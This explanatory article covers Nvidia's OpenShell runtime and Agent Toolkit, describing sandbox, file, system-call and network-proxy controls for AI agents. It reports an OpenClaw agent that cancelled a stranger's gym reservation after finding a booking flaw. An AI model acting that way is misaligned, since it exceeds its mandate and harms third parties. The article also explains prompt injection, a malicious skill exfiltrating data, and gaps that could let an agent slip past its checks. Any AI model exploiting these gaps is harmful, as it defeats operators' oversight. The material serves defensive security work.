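# Nvidia's Agent Toolkit and the OpenShell runtime for AI agents

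## What Nvidia released in March 2026

The Nvidia Agent Toolkit is a collection of open-source software and AI models for building AI agents. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, announced it on 16 March 2026 at GTC, its yearly developer conference, in San Jose, California. Much of the collection already existed, and the new part was OpenShell, a program that runs an agent in a sandbox (an isolated environment) and applies written rules about which files, network addresses and AI models the agent may use.

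An agent here is a program that uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. If someone asks why a piece of code fails, a chatbot replies with a suggestion, while an agent opens the files, changes them, runs the code and tries again until it works. A language model only produces text, so other software, called a harness, has to turn that text into actions.

A harness works in a loop. It sends the model the goal and a list of available tools, and the model returns the name of a tool and the input for it. The harness then runs the tool, adds the result to the text the model has received so far (its context) and sends everything back for the next step. In a press release of 1 June, Nvidia (2026) listed the functions of a harness as orchestration, context, memory, tool use and security. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are well-known harnesses for programming.

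"Claw" is Nvidia's word for an agent that keeps working unsupervised. The word comes from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that surged in popularity in the months before the conference. According to Nvidia's technical post on the launch, claws remember things from one session to the next, start subagents to handle parts of a job, write code to give themselves new abilities, and keep running after their owner closes the laptop.

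### The parts of the toolkit

| Part | What it does | Before March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron | A family of AI models with downloadable weights, which operators can run on their own machines | Existing |
| AI-Q | A blueprint, or working template, for an agent that searches sources and writes cited reports | Existing; first version announced in March 2025 |
| Skills, such as cuOpt | Packages that let an agent use specialised software; cuOpt solves routing and scheduling problems | cuOpt is an older library |
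| OpenShell | Runs agents in sandboxes and enforces rules on them | New |
| NeMo Agent Toolkit | A programming library for connecting agents to data and tools, measuring them and tuning them | Existing, at first under other names |

Nvidia wrote in its press release that the toolkit "now includes" OpenShell, which suggested that the toolkit already existed. Reporters at the conference treated it as new, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches NemoClaw, Agent Toolkit to enhance AI agents* (2026) described it as debuting that day. Both descriptions are defensible, because Nvidia launched the bundle in March 2026 but had announced several of its main parts at GTC a year earlier. These included the Llama Nemotron models, the AI-Q Blueprint and a library then named AgentIQ (Nvidia, 2025). At the time, Nvidia presented AI-Q as a building block of AI Enterprise, its software platform for companies.

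OpenShell's code repository dates from 24 February 2026, less than three weeks before the announcement, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects. In an early README, the introductory file that comes with the code, Nvidia called OpenShell alpha software and "proof-of-life", fit for one developer with one environment. Chief executive Jensen Huang made a much bigger claim in the keynote, saying that OpenShell and a companion product could serve as "the policy engine of all the SaaS companies in the world", according to Nvidia's live coverage (Nvidia, 2026). (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that companies rent over the internet.) In June Nvidia still listed OpenShell as an early preview.

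### Three similar names

Nvidia's documentation mentions the AI-Q Blueprint, the NeMo Agent Toolkit and the Agent Toolkit. These are different kinds of things, but readers will probably confuse them.

The AI-Q Blueprint is a template for a complete application that researches users' questions and answers them. Nvidia's release notice, *Now Available*, called it a free reference implementation for agents that connect to a company's own data. The version in the 2026 toolkit combines Nemotron models with a more expensive frontier model, and it ranked first on two research benchmarks when it was released.

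The NeMo Agent Toolkit is a library for programmers, and most of the confusion comes from its earlier names. It began in March 2025 as AgentIQ. Nvidia then renamed it the Agent Intelligence toolkit, which its documentation for version 1.1 shortened to "AIQ toolkit". For a while, Nvidia had both an AIQ toolkit and an AI-Q Blueprint that used it. According to Nvidia's release notes, the library took its present name with version 1.2.0, to match the company's NeMo family of products. Nvidia told users that the technology and the plans for it had not changed.

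In the introductory example in Nvidia's README for the library, the programmer writes a short YAML text file that names a tool (a Wikipedia search), a model (a small Nemotron) and a pattern for the agent to follow (reason, act, look at the result, repeat). One command then runs the agent on a request to list five subspecies of aardvark. The library can also record where an agent spends its time, down to single tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and it can compare different settings. The README lists support for adding sandboxes, which confine an agent, to existing agents as future work. OpenShell also takes its instructions from a YAML file, which is easy to confuse with the library's. OpenShell's file, called the policy, sets out what an agent is allowed to do rather than describing its task.

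"Agent Toolkit", without "NeMo", is the collective name for all of these products, but what it covers has changed. In March, SiliconANGLE described the toolkit and NemoClaw as separate new products that shared OpenShell and the Nemotron models. By the June press release, NemoClaw was part of the toolkit, and AI-Q was listed among the software libraries that agents could use as skills. Nvidia's current product page also includes BioNeMo and Omniverse, the company's software for biology and for 3D simulation. It is safer to treat "Agent Toolkit" as a brand for whatever Nvidia currently offers to people building agents, and to ask about the parts by name.

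### OpenClaw and NemoClaw

OpenClaw came from Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, rather than from Nvidia. He published the first version in November 2025 under the name Warelay. Willison (2026) found in the project's version history that it later went through several other names, including CLAWDIS, Clawdbot and Moltbot, before becoming OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. OpenAI hired Steinberger in February. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, reported that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and stay open source, with OpenAI's continued support.

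The program runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Telegram. Fortune (2026) described it as "always on", able to manage email and operate a web browser without waiting for a prompt at each step. By early March the project had about 247,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. At GTC, Huang called it "the most popular open source project in the history of humanity" and said every company needed an OpenClaw strategy.

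Many companies had reason to hesitate to use OpenClaw. It needs access to its owner's email to handle it, and it becomes more useful as the owner connects more accounts. Experts cited by Fortune warned that such agents make too many mistakes, could go rogue and are vulnerable to malware. One of OpenClaw's maintainers told people who couldn't use a command line to avoid it. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted its use in state agencies and banks.

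NemoClaw is Nvidia's ready-made installation for people who still want to use OpenClaw. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Debuts Agent Toolkit And NemoClaw At GTC For Faster, Safer* reported that one command installs OpenClaw, the Nemotron models and OpenShell, already set up to work together. OpenClaw is the agent, which runs on a Nemotron model, and OpenShell is the runtime that confines the agent.

Nvidia has also changed how it describes NemoClaw. It first documented NemoClaw as a plugin that ran OpenClaw inside OpenShell, with a Nemotron model on Nvidia's cloud service. NemoClaw has since become a set of blueprints that can also install two other agents, Hermes from Nous Research and Deep Agents from LangChain. In its current documentation, Nvidia still calls it an early preview, meant for one trusted operator on one machine.

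OpenShell doesn't depend on either of them. Nvidia's launch post gives a single command that starts OpenClaw in an OpenShell sandbox, and Claude Code or Codex can run there too without changes to their code. So a company with no interest in OpenClaw might still want OpenShell for the coding agents its programmers already use.

### Why the rules sit outside the agent

The danger OpenShell addresses comes from the loop described above. Everything the agent reads, including web pages, emails, files and the output of other programs, goes into the same context as its owner's instructions. A language model cannot reliably distinguish those instructions from text that merely looks like them. An attacker can therefore plant instructions in material the agent is likely to read, and the model may follow them. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

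In a plain chatbot, a planted instruction mostly just causes a bad answer. Nvidia's post contrasts that with an agent that has a command line always open, live credentials (working passwords and access keys), the power to rewrite its own tools and "six hours of accumulated context". Such an agent can act on the instruction at once, with its owner's rights. The long context adds to the risk because it may hold private material worth stealing, and because a sentence planted in the first hour can still influence the model in the fifth.

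Skills and subagents increase the risk. Nvidia's post describes each third-party skill as an unreviewed program with access to the user's files. An OpenClaw skill is essentially a folder with a page of written instructions, so a malicious one can do harm through text alone. In January 2026, before the launch, Cisco's AI security researchers tested a third-party OpenClaw skill and found that it sent data out and carried out prompt injection without the user noticing. Subagents can inherit permissions that nobody meant them to have.

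Agents also cause trouble during ordinary errands. Willison quotes an OpenClaw agent that was working on a gym's online waiting list in August 2026. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, tested this by cancelling the reservation of the first person on the list, and reported that its user had moved from fourth place to third.

Harnesses do have safeguards. Some are written instructions to the model about what it must not do. These share the weakness just described, since they are more text in the same context and a well-made injection can outweigh them. Others are checks in the harness's own code, such as a prompt that asks the user before a risky command runs. These are harder to defeat, but they usually run on the same machine and with the same permissions as the agent's commands. An agent with unrestricted command-line access may be able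 to edit the settings that control the check, or start another program that bypasses it. Nvidia describes this arrangement as a long-running process "policing itself". In its post, Nvidia calls the internal guardrails of Claude Code and Cursor, another coding tool, valuable, but objects that they sit inside the agent, so whatever takes over the agent may take them over too.

Nvidia says existing methods can reliably give an agent only two of safety, capability and autonomy. An agent without access to tools and data is safe and can run alone, but can't finish the job. One that asks permission at every step is safe and capable, but needs constant supervision. An agent with full access and no supervision is capable and autonomous, but relies only on its own guardrails for safety.

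OpenShell addresses this with what Nvidia calls out-of-process enforcement: a separate program, which the agent cannot reach, applies the rules. Suppose an agent is sorting a mailbox, and hidden text in one message tells it to find the owner's SSH keys (files that grant access to other computers) and upload them. On an ordinary computer, both steps would probably succeed. According to Nvidia's documentation, an agent in OpenShell can open only the files and folders that the policy lists, so the attempt to read the keys fails. If the agent had obtained some other secret, the upload would also fail, because the sandbox refuses connections to any address the policy doesn't approve. The injection still works on the model, which keeps trying to follow the attacker's instructions, but the agent can't carry out either step.

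Nvidia later described this more fully as a separation of agent behaviour, policy definition and policy enforcement. The model and its harness produce the behaviour, people in the organisation write the policy, and OpenShell enforces it. This lets a company apply the same rules to agents from different makers without relying on each maker's safeguards.

In the same post, Nvidia also claims that an agent in OpenShell cannot leak credentials or private data "even if compromised". This is too strong, because Nvidia says a few paragraphs later that the agent can't move data out of its sandbox unless the policy allows it, and most useful policies allow some data out. The mail-sorting agent presumably has permission to reach the mail server, and could send a stolen document through it. In the launch post, Nvidia supports its claims only by describing OpenShell's design, and reports no trials in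 which anyone attacked it. By September, Nvidia (2026) was proposing a further layer of enforcement in hardware.

Nvidia compares OpenShell to a web browser and the agent to a page open in one of its tabs. A browser runs code written by strangers, so it isolates each page from the others and from the files on the disk. A page can use the camera only through the browser, which asks the user for permission. The page's code can't override the decision because the browser controls access. In the launch post, Nvidia also compares today's software for running agents to the early web, powerful but without sandboxing, permissions or isolation.

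The browser comparison works for the mechanism but less well for permissions. A web page needs almost nothing from the computer it runs on, so a browser can refuse nearly everything by default and few people will notice. An agent is useful because it can access files, accounts and services. Browser makers also settled on a short list of permissions that suits nearly every site, whereas someone has to write an OpenShell policy to fit a particular job. If the policy is too narrow, the agent gets stuck. Nvidia lets the agent propose a change for a person to approve, but this brings back a milder form of the interruptions that autonomy was meant to remove.

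## How OpenShell starts an agent and limits its files and processes

After installing OpenShell, a programmer can start Claude Code in a sandbox by running `openshell sandbox create -- claude` in a terminal. The word after the two dashes names the program to run.

Three OpenShell programs carry out this command. The gateway creates and manages sandboxes and stores their policies. Each sandbox has its own supervisor, which checks what the agent tries to send out. A smaller program inside the sandbox starts the agent and applies the limits on files and processes. Nvidia has moved work between these programs since March, and this paragraph describes how it is divided as of November 2026.

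### From the command to the running agent

The command goes to the gateway. On a laptop, the gateway is a background service that only programs on the same machine can reach. According to Nvidia's developer guide, the installer starts this service, which comes with certificates that the command-line tool and the gateway use to authenticate each other. A company would more likely run one gateway for a whole team on Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers across many machines. The user types the same command in both cases.

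OpenShell can create a sandbox as a container or a virtual machine. A container is a program packaged with its own files and run apart from the machine's other programs. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every request to open a file, start a program or use the network. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel. The gateway has drivers for Docker and Podman (containers on a single machine), Kubernetes (containers across a cluster of machines) and MicroVM (small virtual machines). Each driver translates "create a sandbox" into its platform's own commands.

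In Nvidia's *Set Up OpenShell on Kubernetes*, the next step creates two pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs containers. The gateway creates one for the supervisor. Agent Sandbox, a separate Kubernetes component, creates the other for the agent at the gateway's request. The supervisor then opens encrypted connections to the agent's pod and to the gateway. The agent's pod is not allowed to open connections itself. When the agent tries to reach a website, its request goes to the supervisor over the connection the supervisor opened, and the supervisor connects to the site only if the policy allows it.

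The supervisor opens the connection to the gateway. Nvidia explained in the May version of *How OpenShell Works* that the gateway would otherwise need a way into every sandbox, and each platform arranges its network differently. A supervisor needs only the gateway's address. It uses the connection to fetch the policy and any later changes. If an update fails, it keeps using the last configuration that worked. The rules therefore stay in force when the connection is lost, but so do any permissions that the operator has since tried to withdraw.

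The program inside the sandbox launches Claude Code last, as a child process, and connects it to the user's terminal. On Linux, a child process inherits its parent's limits, and so does everything the child starts. According to Nvidia's product page, *OpenShell*, the controls stay in place when an agent runs code it has generated or launches further processes. This matters for a coding agent because it does most of its work through other programs, such as compilers, test runners and scripts it has just written.

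### Which files the agent can open

Linux normally lets a program open any file its user account can open, so an agent on an ordinary laptop can read its owner's keys. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, adds a check for each process. A process gives the kernel a list of folders and what it may do in each, and the kernel then refuses all other file access by that process and its descendants. The process can tighten these limits later but can't loosen them.

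The June edition of *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* lists the default file permissions. The agent could read the system folders `/usr`, `/lib`, `/etc` and `/var/log`, and could write to `/sandbox`, its working folder, and `/tmp`, which is for temporary files. OpenShell added `/app` if it existed. All other paths were closed. So the agent could run the container's programs and read the system's settings, but not change either. An agent that could write to system folders might replace a program with another of the same name, add a certificate to the ones the system trusts, or make a familiar web address lead to a different machine.

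These folders belong to the container, not the computer it runs on. The owner's documents and keys aren't in the container unless someone shares or copies them into it, so Landlock is a second barrier for those files. It does more to protect the container's own contents, and files that an operator exposes by sharing a large folder with the agent and forgetting what else is in it.

An operator can change both lists in the policy before the agent starts. OpenShell rejects a policy that gives write access to the whole disk, lists more than 256 paths, or includes a path with `..`, which means "one folder up" and can make the path lead somewhere unexpected. According to Nvidia's current overview, OpenShell locks file and process rules when it creates a sandbox, but network rules can change during a run. To give an agent access to another folder, the operator must destroy the sandbox and create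 a new one.

The June guide also contained a default that weakened the file rules. Landlock exists only in Linux kernels from version 5.13 onwards. Under a setting called `best_effort`, which was the default, OpenShell would start a sandbox on an older kernel anyway, without the Landlock rules. The agent could then open any file that its user account could open, and the operator would get only a high-severity entry in the security log. The same happened if OpenShell couldn't open any of the folders on the list. (One missing folder is less of a problem, since Landlock refuses access to whatever the list leaves out.)

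Nvidia recommended `best_effort` for development and `hard_requirement` wherever a gap in file protection would be unacceptable, because `hard_requirement` stops the sandbox from starting if there is a gap. `best_effort` is a strange default for a security product. It spares a developer on an old machine an error message, but someone who installed OpenShell because of Nvidia's launch claims and doesn't read security logs could run an agent for months without the file protection they thought they had.

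Nvidia has since reversed this on at least one platform. According to its November instructions for *OpenShift*, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, a sandbox won't start if the kernel fails a test for Landlock. The instructions require OpenShift 4.19 or later, because Red Hat built the kernels of versions 4.16 to 4.18 without Landlock. Those kernels are version 5.14, so an operator who checked only the version number would have thought they supported it. The change on OpenShift doesn't prove that Docker or Podman on a laptop now behaves the same way. Anyone who relies on the file rules there can test them by opening a shell in the sandbox and trying to read a folder that isn't on the list.

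### What the agent's processes can do

A process can also do damage without opening a forbidden file, for example by reading another program's memory or attaching a new file system. To do either, it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel for a service. Linux has several hundred system calls, and most programs use a small share of them. Seccomp, another kernel feature, lets a process install a filter that refuses some system calls.

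Seccomp and Landlock complement each other. A seccomp filter can block the system call that mounts a disk, but it can't filter by file path, so it can't enforce a rule like "read this folder but not that one". Landlock can enforce such rules, but it doesn't restrict most other system calls.

In June, OpenShell's filter refused 21 system calls outright and several more under certain conditions. Operators couldn't change the list. These are some of the main ones:

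| System call | What it does | Why OpenShell refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| `mount`, `pivot_root`, `move_mount` | Attach or rearrange file systems | They can help a process escape from its container |
| `ptrace`, `process_vm_readv` | Control another process or read its memory | The agent could spy on other programs or take secrets from them |
| `io_uring_setup` | Sets up a queue for file and network operations | Operations in the queue don't pass through the filter as ordinary system calls |
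| `bpf` | Loads small programs into the kernel | It gives the agent a direct route into the kernel |
| `unshare`, when it creates a user namespace | Gives a process administrator powers within a private environment | It exposes parts of the kernel that ordinary users can't normally reach |

OpenShell also blocked certain kinds of network socket, including Bluetooth and raw packet sockets. It allowed ordinary internet sockets because the agent needed them to reach the proxy that checked its traffic.

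The filter blocks a list of system calls and allows all others. Nvidia probably had little choice, because a coding agent runs so many different programs that a short list of permitted calls would keep breaking them. But if a later kernel adds a dangerous call, the filter will allow it until Nvidia adds it to the list. On OpenShift, the containers also use the platform's standard filter, which adds some protection.

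Root, the administrator account on Linux, can override most file permissions and change the system, so OpenShell ran the agent under an ordinary user account named `sandbox` and rejected any policy that specified root. It also set a flag called `no_new_privs`, which prevents a process from gaining extra privileges by starting another program. With this flag set, `sudo`, the usual command for running something as administrator, fails even if the agent knows the password.

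Under these controls, an agent can still do a lot of harm inside its own space, such as deleting everything in `/sandbox`, including its owner's work if the only copy is there. Nvidia's guide lists fork bombs, programs that keep copying themselves until the machine stops responding, among the threats that the process controls address. But none of the process controls in the guide limits how many processes an agent may start, so any protection would have to come from the container platform.

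### Why the order of the restrictions matters

In the June design, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and launched the agent itself. It started with more power than the agent should have, because it needed that power to build the sandbox, and then gave it up in stages:

1. The supervisor used its administrator powers to set up a network namespace, a private network whose only exit led to the proxy.
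2. It set `no_new_privs` and blocked a short list of system calls for itself, including those for attaching file systems and loading new code into the kernel.
3. It started a child process, which entered the network namespace.
4. The child switched from root to the `sandbox` account.
5. The child turned off core dumps, the copies of a program's memory that Linux can write to disk after a crash. Such a copy could contain passwords.
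6. The child applied the Landlock file rules.
7. The child applied the full seccomp filter, and the agent's program then took its place.

Nvidia gives two reasons for this order. Setting up the private network takes administrator privileges, so the supervisor had to do it before those privileges were dropped. To switch accounts, the child had to read `/etc/passwd` and `/etc/group`, where Linux lists its users and groups. Landlock might block access to those files, so it had to be applied after the switch.

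The list of refused calls suggests another reason for applying seccomp last. The full filter blocks `setns`, which the child used to enter the network namespace in step 3, so installing the filter first would have made that step fail. For the same reason, the supervisor had only a partial filter in step 2.

To prepare for Landlock, the supervisor opened the listed folders before it created the child, while it still had the rights to do so. The child applied the Landlock rules after giving up those rights. After the account switch, OpenShell also checked that the account had changed, because an undetected failure could leave the agent running as root.

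All seven steps finished before the agent ran its first instruction, so it could not act before the limits took effect. It also couldn't undo them afterwards.

Nvidia has since removed most of the need to drop privileges in stages. According to Nvidia's current architecture documentation, the agent's side of the sandbox uses one ordinary account and has none of Linux's capabilities, the separate powers that together make up root's authority. OpenShell still uses Landlock, and it now also uses seccomp to handle the agent's network requests. With seccomp, the kernel can pause a network call and notify a second program instead of refusing the call. OpenShell's program in the sandbox uses this to pass the agent's requests to the supervisor.

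### How the supervisor moved out of the sandbox

The early version of Nvidia's *How OpenShell Works* described OpenShell as a complete small Kubernetes cluster running inside one Docker container, with a pod for each sandbox. This was convenient for a single developer, who needed only Docker, but much less so for a company that already had a Kubernetes cluster and didn't want a second one inside a container. In April, Nvidia's documentation still described OpenShell as running inside a Docker container.

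Nvidia (2026) announced on 11 May that version 0.0.37 had "pluggable compute drivers" for Docker, Podman, Kubernetes and MicroVM. The gateway could now create sandboxes directly on whichever of these platforms a company used. Users had to recreate their gateway before upgrading.

Nvidia wrote in *Sandbox Compute Drivers* that every driver still ran the supervisor inside the sandbox workload, alongside the agent. In July this remained the only arrangement Nvidia supported on Kubernetes, according to *Kubernetes Sandbox Topology*, although others were "still being designed". On 21 October, Nvidia (2026) wrote in a technical post that the supervisor "runs completely separate to the sandbox".

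Both descriptions were correct when Nvidia wrote them, and the October one still is. In the November setup instructions, the gateway creates separate pods for the supervisor and the agent, and the current architecture documentation describes them as separate boundaries on every platform. The supervisor and the agent communicate through a single authenticated channel, which is a local socket on Docker and Podman and a network connection on Kubernetes. Nvidia probably made the change in version 0.1.0, since its overview lists "new isolation primitives" among the new features of the 0.1 series.

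The change is easiest to see on Kubernetes:

| | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the supervisor runs | In the agent's container | In a pod of its own |
| What launches the agent | The supervisor | A smaller program in the agent's pod |
| Extra Linux capabilities in the agent's container | `SYS_ADMIN`, `NET_ADMIN`, `SYS_PTRACE` and `SYSLOG` | None |
| What checks network requests | The supervisor, beside the agent | The supervisor, from its own pod |

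`SYS_ADMIN` covers so many administrative tasks that it comes close to full root. In July the container had it because the supervisor needed it to build the sandbox. The agent did not have it, because the supervisor removed the agent's privileges before launch. But an agent that escaped its limits would have been in the same container as the supervisor, which enforced the rules, and might have been able to gain the supervisor's privileges. Kubernetes can reduce this risk by mapping root inside a container to an unprivileged account outside it, but in June OpenShell left that option off by default.

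Nvidia's launch claim of "out-of-process" enforcement was therefore true in March in a fairly narrow sense. The supervisor was a separate process, but it ran in the same container as the agent, and the agent's own restrictions kept the two apart. Today, an agent that breaks through those restrictions finds no supervisor in its container and no special privileges to gain. This is a real improvement, and judgments of OpenShell based on its design before the autumn are worth revisiting. The separation is less complete than "completely separate" suggests, because containers on the same machine share a kernel. Red Hat (2026) warned in July that an attack on the kernel could corrupt OpenShell's enforcement.

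The new design also depends on the program that remains in the sandbox. Nvidia acknowledges that this program shares a boundary with an untrusted agent, and therefore excludes it from policy decisions. But the sandbox program reports which program is making each network request, and OpenShell's network rules depend on that information. An attacker who took control of the sandbox program could presumably attribute one program's request to another and use the other program's permissions. The supervisor would still refuse any address that the policy doesn't allow at least one program to reach.

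On Kubernetes, the separation also depends on the cluster's network software. OpenShell creates rules that forbid the agent's pod from opening its own connections, but Kubernetes accepts these rules even if the network software doesn't enforce them. In that case, the agent may be able to bypass the supervisor and connect directly to the internet, even though the installation looks normal. Nvidia warns about this at the top of its setup instructions and tells operators to check their cluster before installing.

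### Releases since March

OpenShell changed quickly during its preview, going from version 0.0.37 on 11 May to 0.0.85 by mid-July. *NVIDIA OpenShell pone límites reales a los agentes de IA* (Blanco, 2026), written for the hosting company Donweb, reports that Nvidia announced version 0.1.0 on 28 September. Nvidia now promises "a stable release cadence" for the 0.1 series.

The Agent Security Index, a directory of security products, lists two later releases. Since version 0.1.6, released on 27 October, a gateway won't start unless its operator has set up some form of authentication. This was overdue, because anyone who can give orders to a gateway can create sandboxes with whatever permissions they like. On Kubernetes, an operator can still accept users without credentials, but Nvidia advises this only for trusted local development or behind a trusted access system. Version 0.1.7, released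 on 3 November, changed the format of the security logs, which broke setups that read the older format. So the 0.1 series is more stable than the preview, but companies that build on it should still expect to adjust their setups occasionally.

When an operator upgrades OpenShell on Kubernetes, sandboxes that are already running keep their old supervisor and sandbox program until they stop. They get the new versions the next time they start, and they keep their working files. An agent that runs for weeks without a break therefore misses any security fixes Nvidia publishes in that time, unless someone restarts its sandbox.

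*NVIDIA Expands Open Source Commitment With OpenShell Donation and New AI Infrastructure* (Barkley, 2026) announced on 10 November that Nvidia was contributing OpenShell to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, a nonprofit within the Linux Foundation. OpenShell is to become a "Sandbox" project, which is the foundation's name for its entry level and is unrelated to sandboxes for agents. The organisations that build OpenShell into their products will govern it.

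## How OpenShell decides which network requests to allow

The supervisor checks an agent's outgoing traffic with a proxy, which compares each request with the policy. If the policy allows the request, the proxy connects to the server and passes data between the agent and the server.

Programs usually learn about a proxy from environment variables, which are settings they can ignore. OpenShell therefore also blocks other routes to the network. According to Nvidia's November 2026 security guide, Docker and Podman turn off networking in the agent's container and leave it one private socket to the supervisor. A virtual machine gets no network device. The barrier is weaker on Kubernetes because it depends on the cluster's network software.

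The proxy uses Open Policy Agent, an open-source engine that evaluates written rules, to decide which requests to allow. No AI model takes part in these decisions, so a web page that has misled the agent can't mislead the proxy in the same way.

### The rule and a short policy

The proxy refuses every connection unless a single entry in the policy matches the host (the server's name), the port (the number of the service on that server) and the program making the call. Nvidia's *About Gateways and Sandboxes* described this rule in April, and it still holds.

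Suppose a company wants an agent to read from GitHub without changing anything there. GitHub's command-line tool, `gh`, gets its data from api.github.com, the site's programming interface for other software. This policy follows the format in Nvidia's *Policy Schema Reference*, as it stood in September:

```yaml
version: 1
network_policies:
  github_read:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.github.com
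        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
        enforcement: enforce
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/bin/gh
```

The first two lines under `endpoints` give the destination, and port 443 is the usual one for encrypted web traffic. `protocol: rest` makes the proxy read each web request instead of only approving the connection. `access: read-only` limits those requests to reading, and `enforcement: enforce` makes the proxy block any that break this limit. `binaries` lists the programs that may use the entry, here only `gh`.

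Network rules can change while a sandbox runs, and an operator can also add this rule with the `openshell policy update` command instead of editing a file. According to Nvidia's *Customize Sandbox Policies*, the command takes the sandbox's name, the program's path and a string specifying the destination and its limits, in this case `api.github.com:443:read-only:rest:enforce`.

With this format, operators can accidentally grant too much access in two ways. First, every program in an entry may reach every host in it, so an entry with two programs and three hosts grants six permissions. The `policy update` command rejects updates that would create a program-host pair the operator didn't specify. Second, an empty list of programs allows any program, though an operator could easily read it as allowing none.

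Host names can contain wildcards, but only in the first part of the name, as in `*.example.com`. OpenShell rejects `*.com` when it loads the policy.

### Identifying the calling program

An ordinary firewall at the edge of a company's network can filter traffic by its destination but not by the program that sent it. The program matters for agents because they often write and download new ones. Under the policy above, a script the agent just wrote can't use the access that `gh` has.

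According to Nvidia, the proxy in the June version of OpenShell identified the program making a request by checking the Linux kernel's record of which file the process was running. A process can display a false name, but the kernel's record still points to the real file. The supervisor now runs outside the sandbox, so it relies on OpenShell's program inside the sandbox for this information.

OpenShell also computes a SHA-256 hash of the file the first time it sees it. The hash is a number calculated from the file's contents, and it changes if the contents change. If the hash is different on a later connection, the proxy refuses the connection. This stops an agent from getting network access by overwriting an approved program with one of its own. The default file rules already protect `gh` because the agent can't write to `/usr`, so the hash matters most for approved programs in folders that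 the agent can change.

Security engineers call this method trust on first use. OpenShell has nothing to compare the first fingerprint with, so if someone tampered with `gh` before the sandbox started, OpenShell records the tampered version as the correct one. OpenShell also can't distinguish an attack from an upgrade, so an operator who replaces an approved program has to restart the sandbox's runtime before the new version can connect.

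According to the November guide, a policy entry matches if it lists either the program that opens the connection or any program that started it, directly or through others. An operator who approves Claude Code therefore doesn't have to list every tool it uses. But nearly every process in the sandbox descends from the agent, so if the policy lists `/usr/local/bin/claude`, the proxy will also accept the connection when the agent launches the download tool curl or a script it has just written. Nvidia's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, a tutorial from November, suggests listing the agent's own program for real work. Doing so keeps the limits on destinations but loses most of the benefit of checking programs.

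Interpreters cause a similar problem. When Python runs a script, the kernel reports Python as the running program. OpenShell uses the script's name only for diagnosis, never to grant access. An entry for `/usr/bin/node` or `/usr/bin/python3` therefore covers any JavaScript or Python the agent writes. One of the example GitHub policies in Nvidia's schema lists `node` next to `gh`. Wildcards in program paths carry the same risk if they cover a folder the agent can write to. Nvidia gives `/sandbox/.vscode-server/**` as an example of a legitimate wildcard, but an agent could put a new program in that folder, and OpenShell would have no earlier fingerprint to compare it with.

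Listing only `gh` avoids most of this. `gh` can run extensions, which would inherit its access as descendant processes, but they could still only read from GitHub.

### Checking where a host name leads

When an entry matches, the proxy itself looks up the numerical address behind the host name, because a harmless-looking name can lead to a sensitive address. On many cloud services, for instance, a machine can request information about itself from the address 169.254.169.254, sometimes including passwords to the company's cloud account. A website's owner can point its name to that address or to a database on the company's internal network. An agent could then reach either one through a proxy that checks only names.

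OpenShell always refuses requests to loopback addresses, which a machine uses to contact itself; link-local addresses, which include the address of the cloud metadata service; and the placeholder address 0.0.0.0. No policy setting can override this. The proxy accepts private addresses, which companies use inside their own networks, if the policy contains the exact host name. If the policy matches the host through a wildcard, the proxy refuses a private address unless the operator has also listed the permitted address range.

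The exception for exact names makes internal services easy to approve, but it also applies to outside sites. If an operator lists `api.example.com` and the domain's owner later points it at a private address, the proxy would apparently connect the agent to whatever machine has that address on the company's network. The risk is narrow because an attacker would need control of a domain the operator had already approved, but it is still a reason to be selective about approving small or little-known sites.

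### Opening encrypted traffic

Almost all web traffic is encrypted with a protocol called TLS. The encryption normally leaves the host a program contacts visible to a proxy, but hides whether the program is downloading a file or deleting one. To apply a read-only rule, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic.

The proxy looks at the first bytes of each connection to recognise TLS. It then answers the program in the real server's place, using a certificate it issued itself, and decrypts the request. If the request passes the checks, the proxy sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

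A program would normally reject the proxy's certificate. So OpenShell creates a certificate authority for each sandbox when it starts, and adds it to the authorities that programs in the sandbox trust. It adds the authority through settings that common tools read, including curl, Git, Node and Python's Requests library. Programs outside the sandbox, including those in other sandboxes, don't trust this authority.

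Some connections fail if the proxy decrypts them. For example, a server may require the program to prove its identity with a certificate, which the proxy can't present for it. An operator can set `tls: skip` for these connections, and the proxy then passes the encrypted data on without reading it. With this setting, the proxy also can't insert the passwords and keys that OpenShell keeps from the agent, because it has to decrypt the traffic to do that.

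### Reading the method and path

Every web request begins with a method and a path. The method describes the kind of action: GET reads, POST usually creates something, PUT and PATCH change it, and DELETE removes it. The path identifies what the request acts on, such as `/repos/octocat/hello-world/issues` for one GitHub project's issues (bug reports and requests). For interfaces that follow this style, called REST, the method and path are often enough to tell a read from a write.

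The `read-only` preset allows the HTTP methods GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, which only fetch information. `read-write` adds POST, PUT and PATCH but not DELETE, and `full` allows everything. An operator can write individual rules instead, for example to let an agent create issues but do nothing else. A star in a path matches any text, including slashes, so a rule for `/repos/*/issues` can cover longer paths than its author intended.

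Deny rules override anything else the policy allows. In one of Nvidia's examples, an agent has read-write access to GitHub, but deny rules stop it from submitting reviews of proposed code changes and from altering the rules that protect important branches. This is a sensible setup for a coding agent because the agent can propose a change but can't approve its own work or remove the requirement that somebody approve it.

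The proxy also compares the host named inside the request with the host the connection was for, and refuses the request if they differ. Many websites share servers, so without this check a program could connect to an approved site and then, inside the encrypted request, ask for a different site on the same server.

### Four requests through the example policy

The table shows what the policy above does with four requests. It assumes that the agent starts curl directly and not through `gh`.

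| Request | Do program, host and port match? | Is the method allowed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gh` reads a project's description (GET) | Yes | Yes | The proxy forwards it |
| `gh` creates an issue (POST) | Yes | No | The proxy blocks it under `enforce`, but logs and forwards it under `audit` |
| curl reads the same description (GET) | No, the policy doesn't list curl | The check never happens | The proxy refuses the connection |
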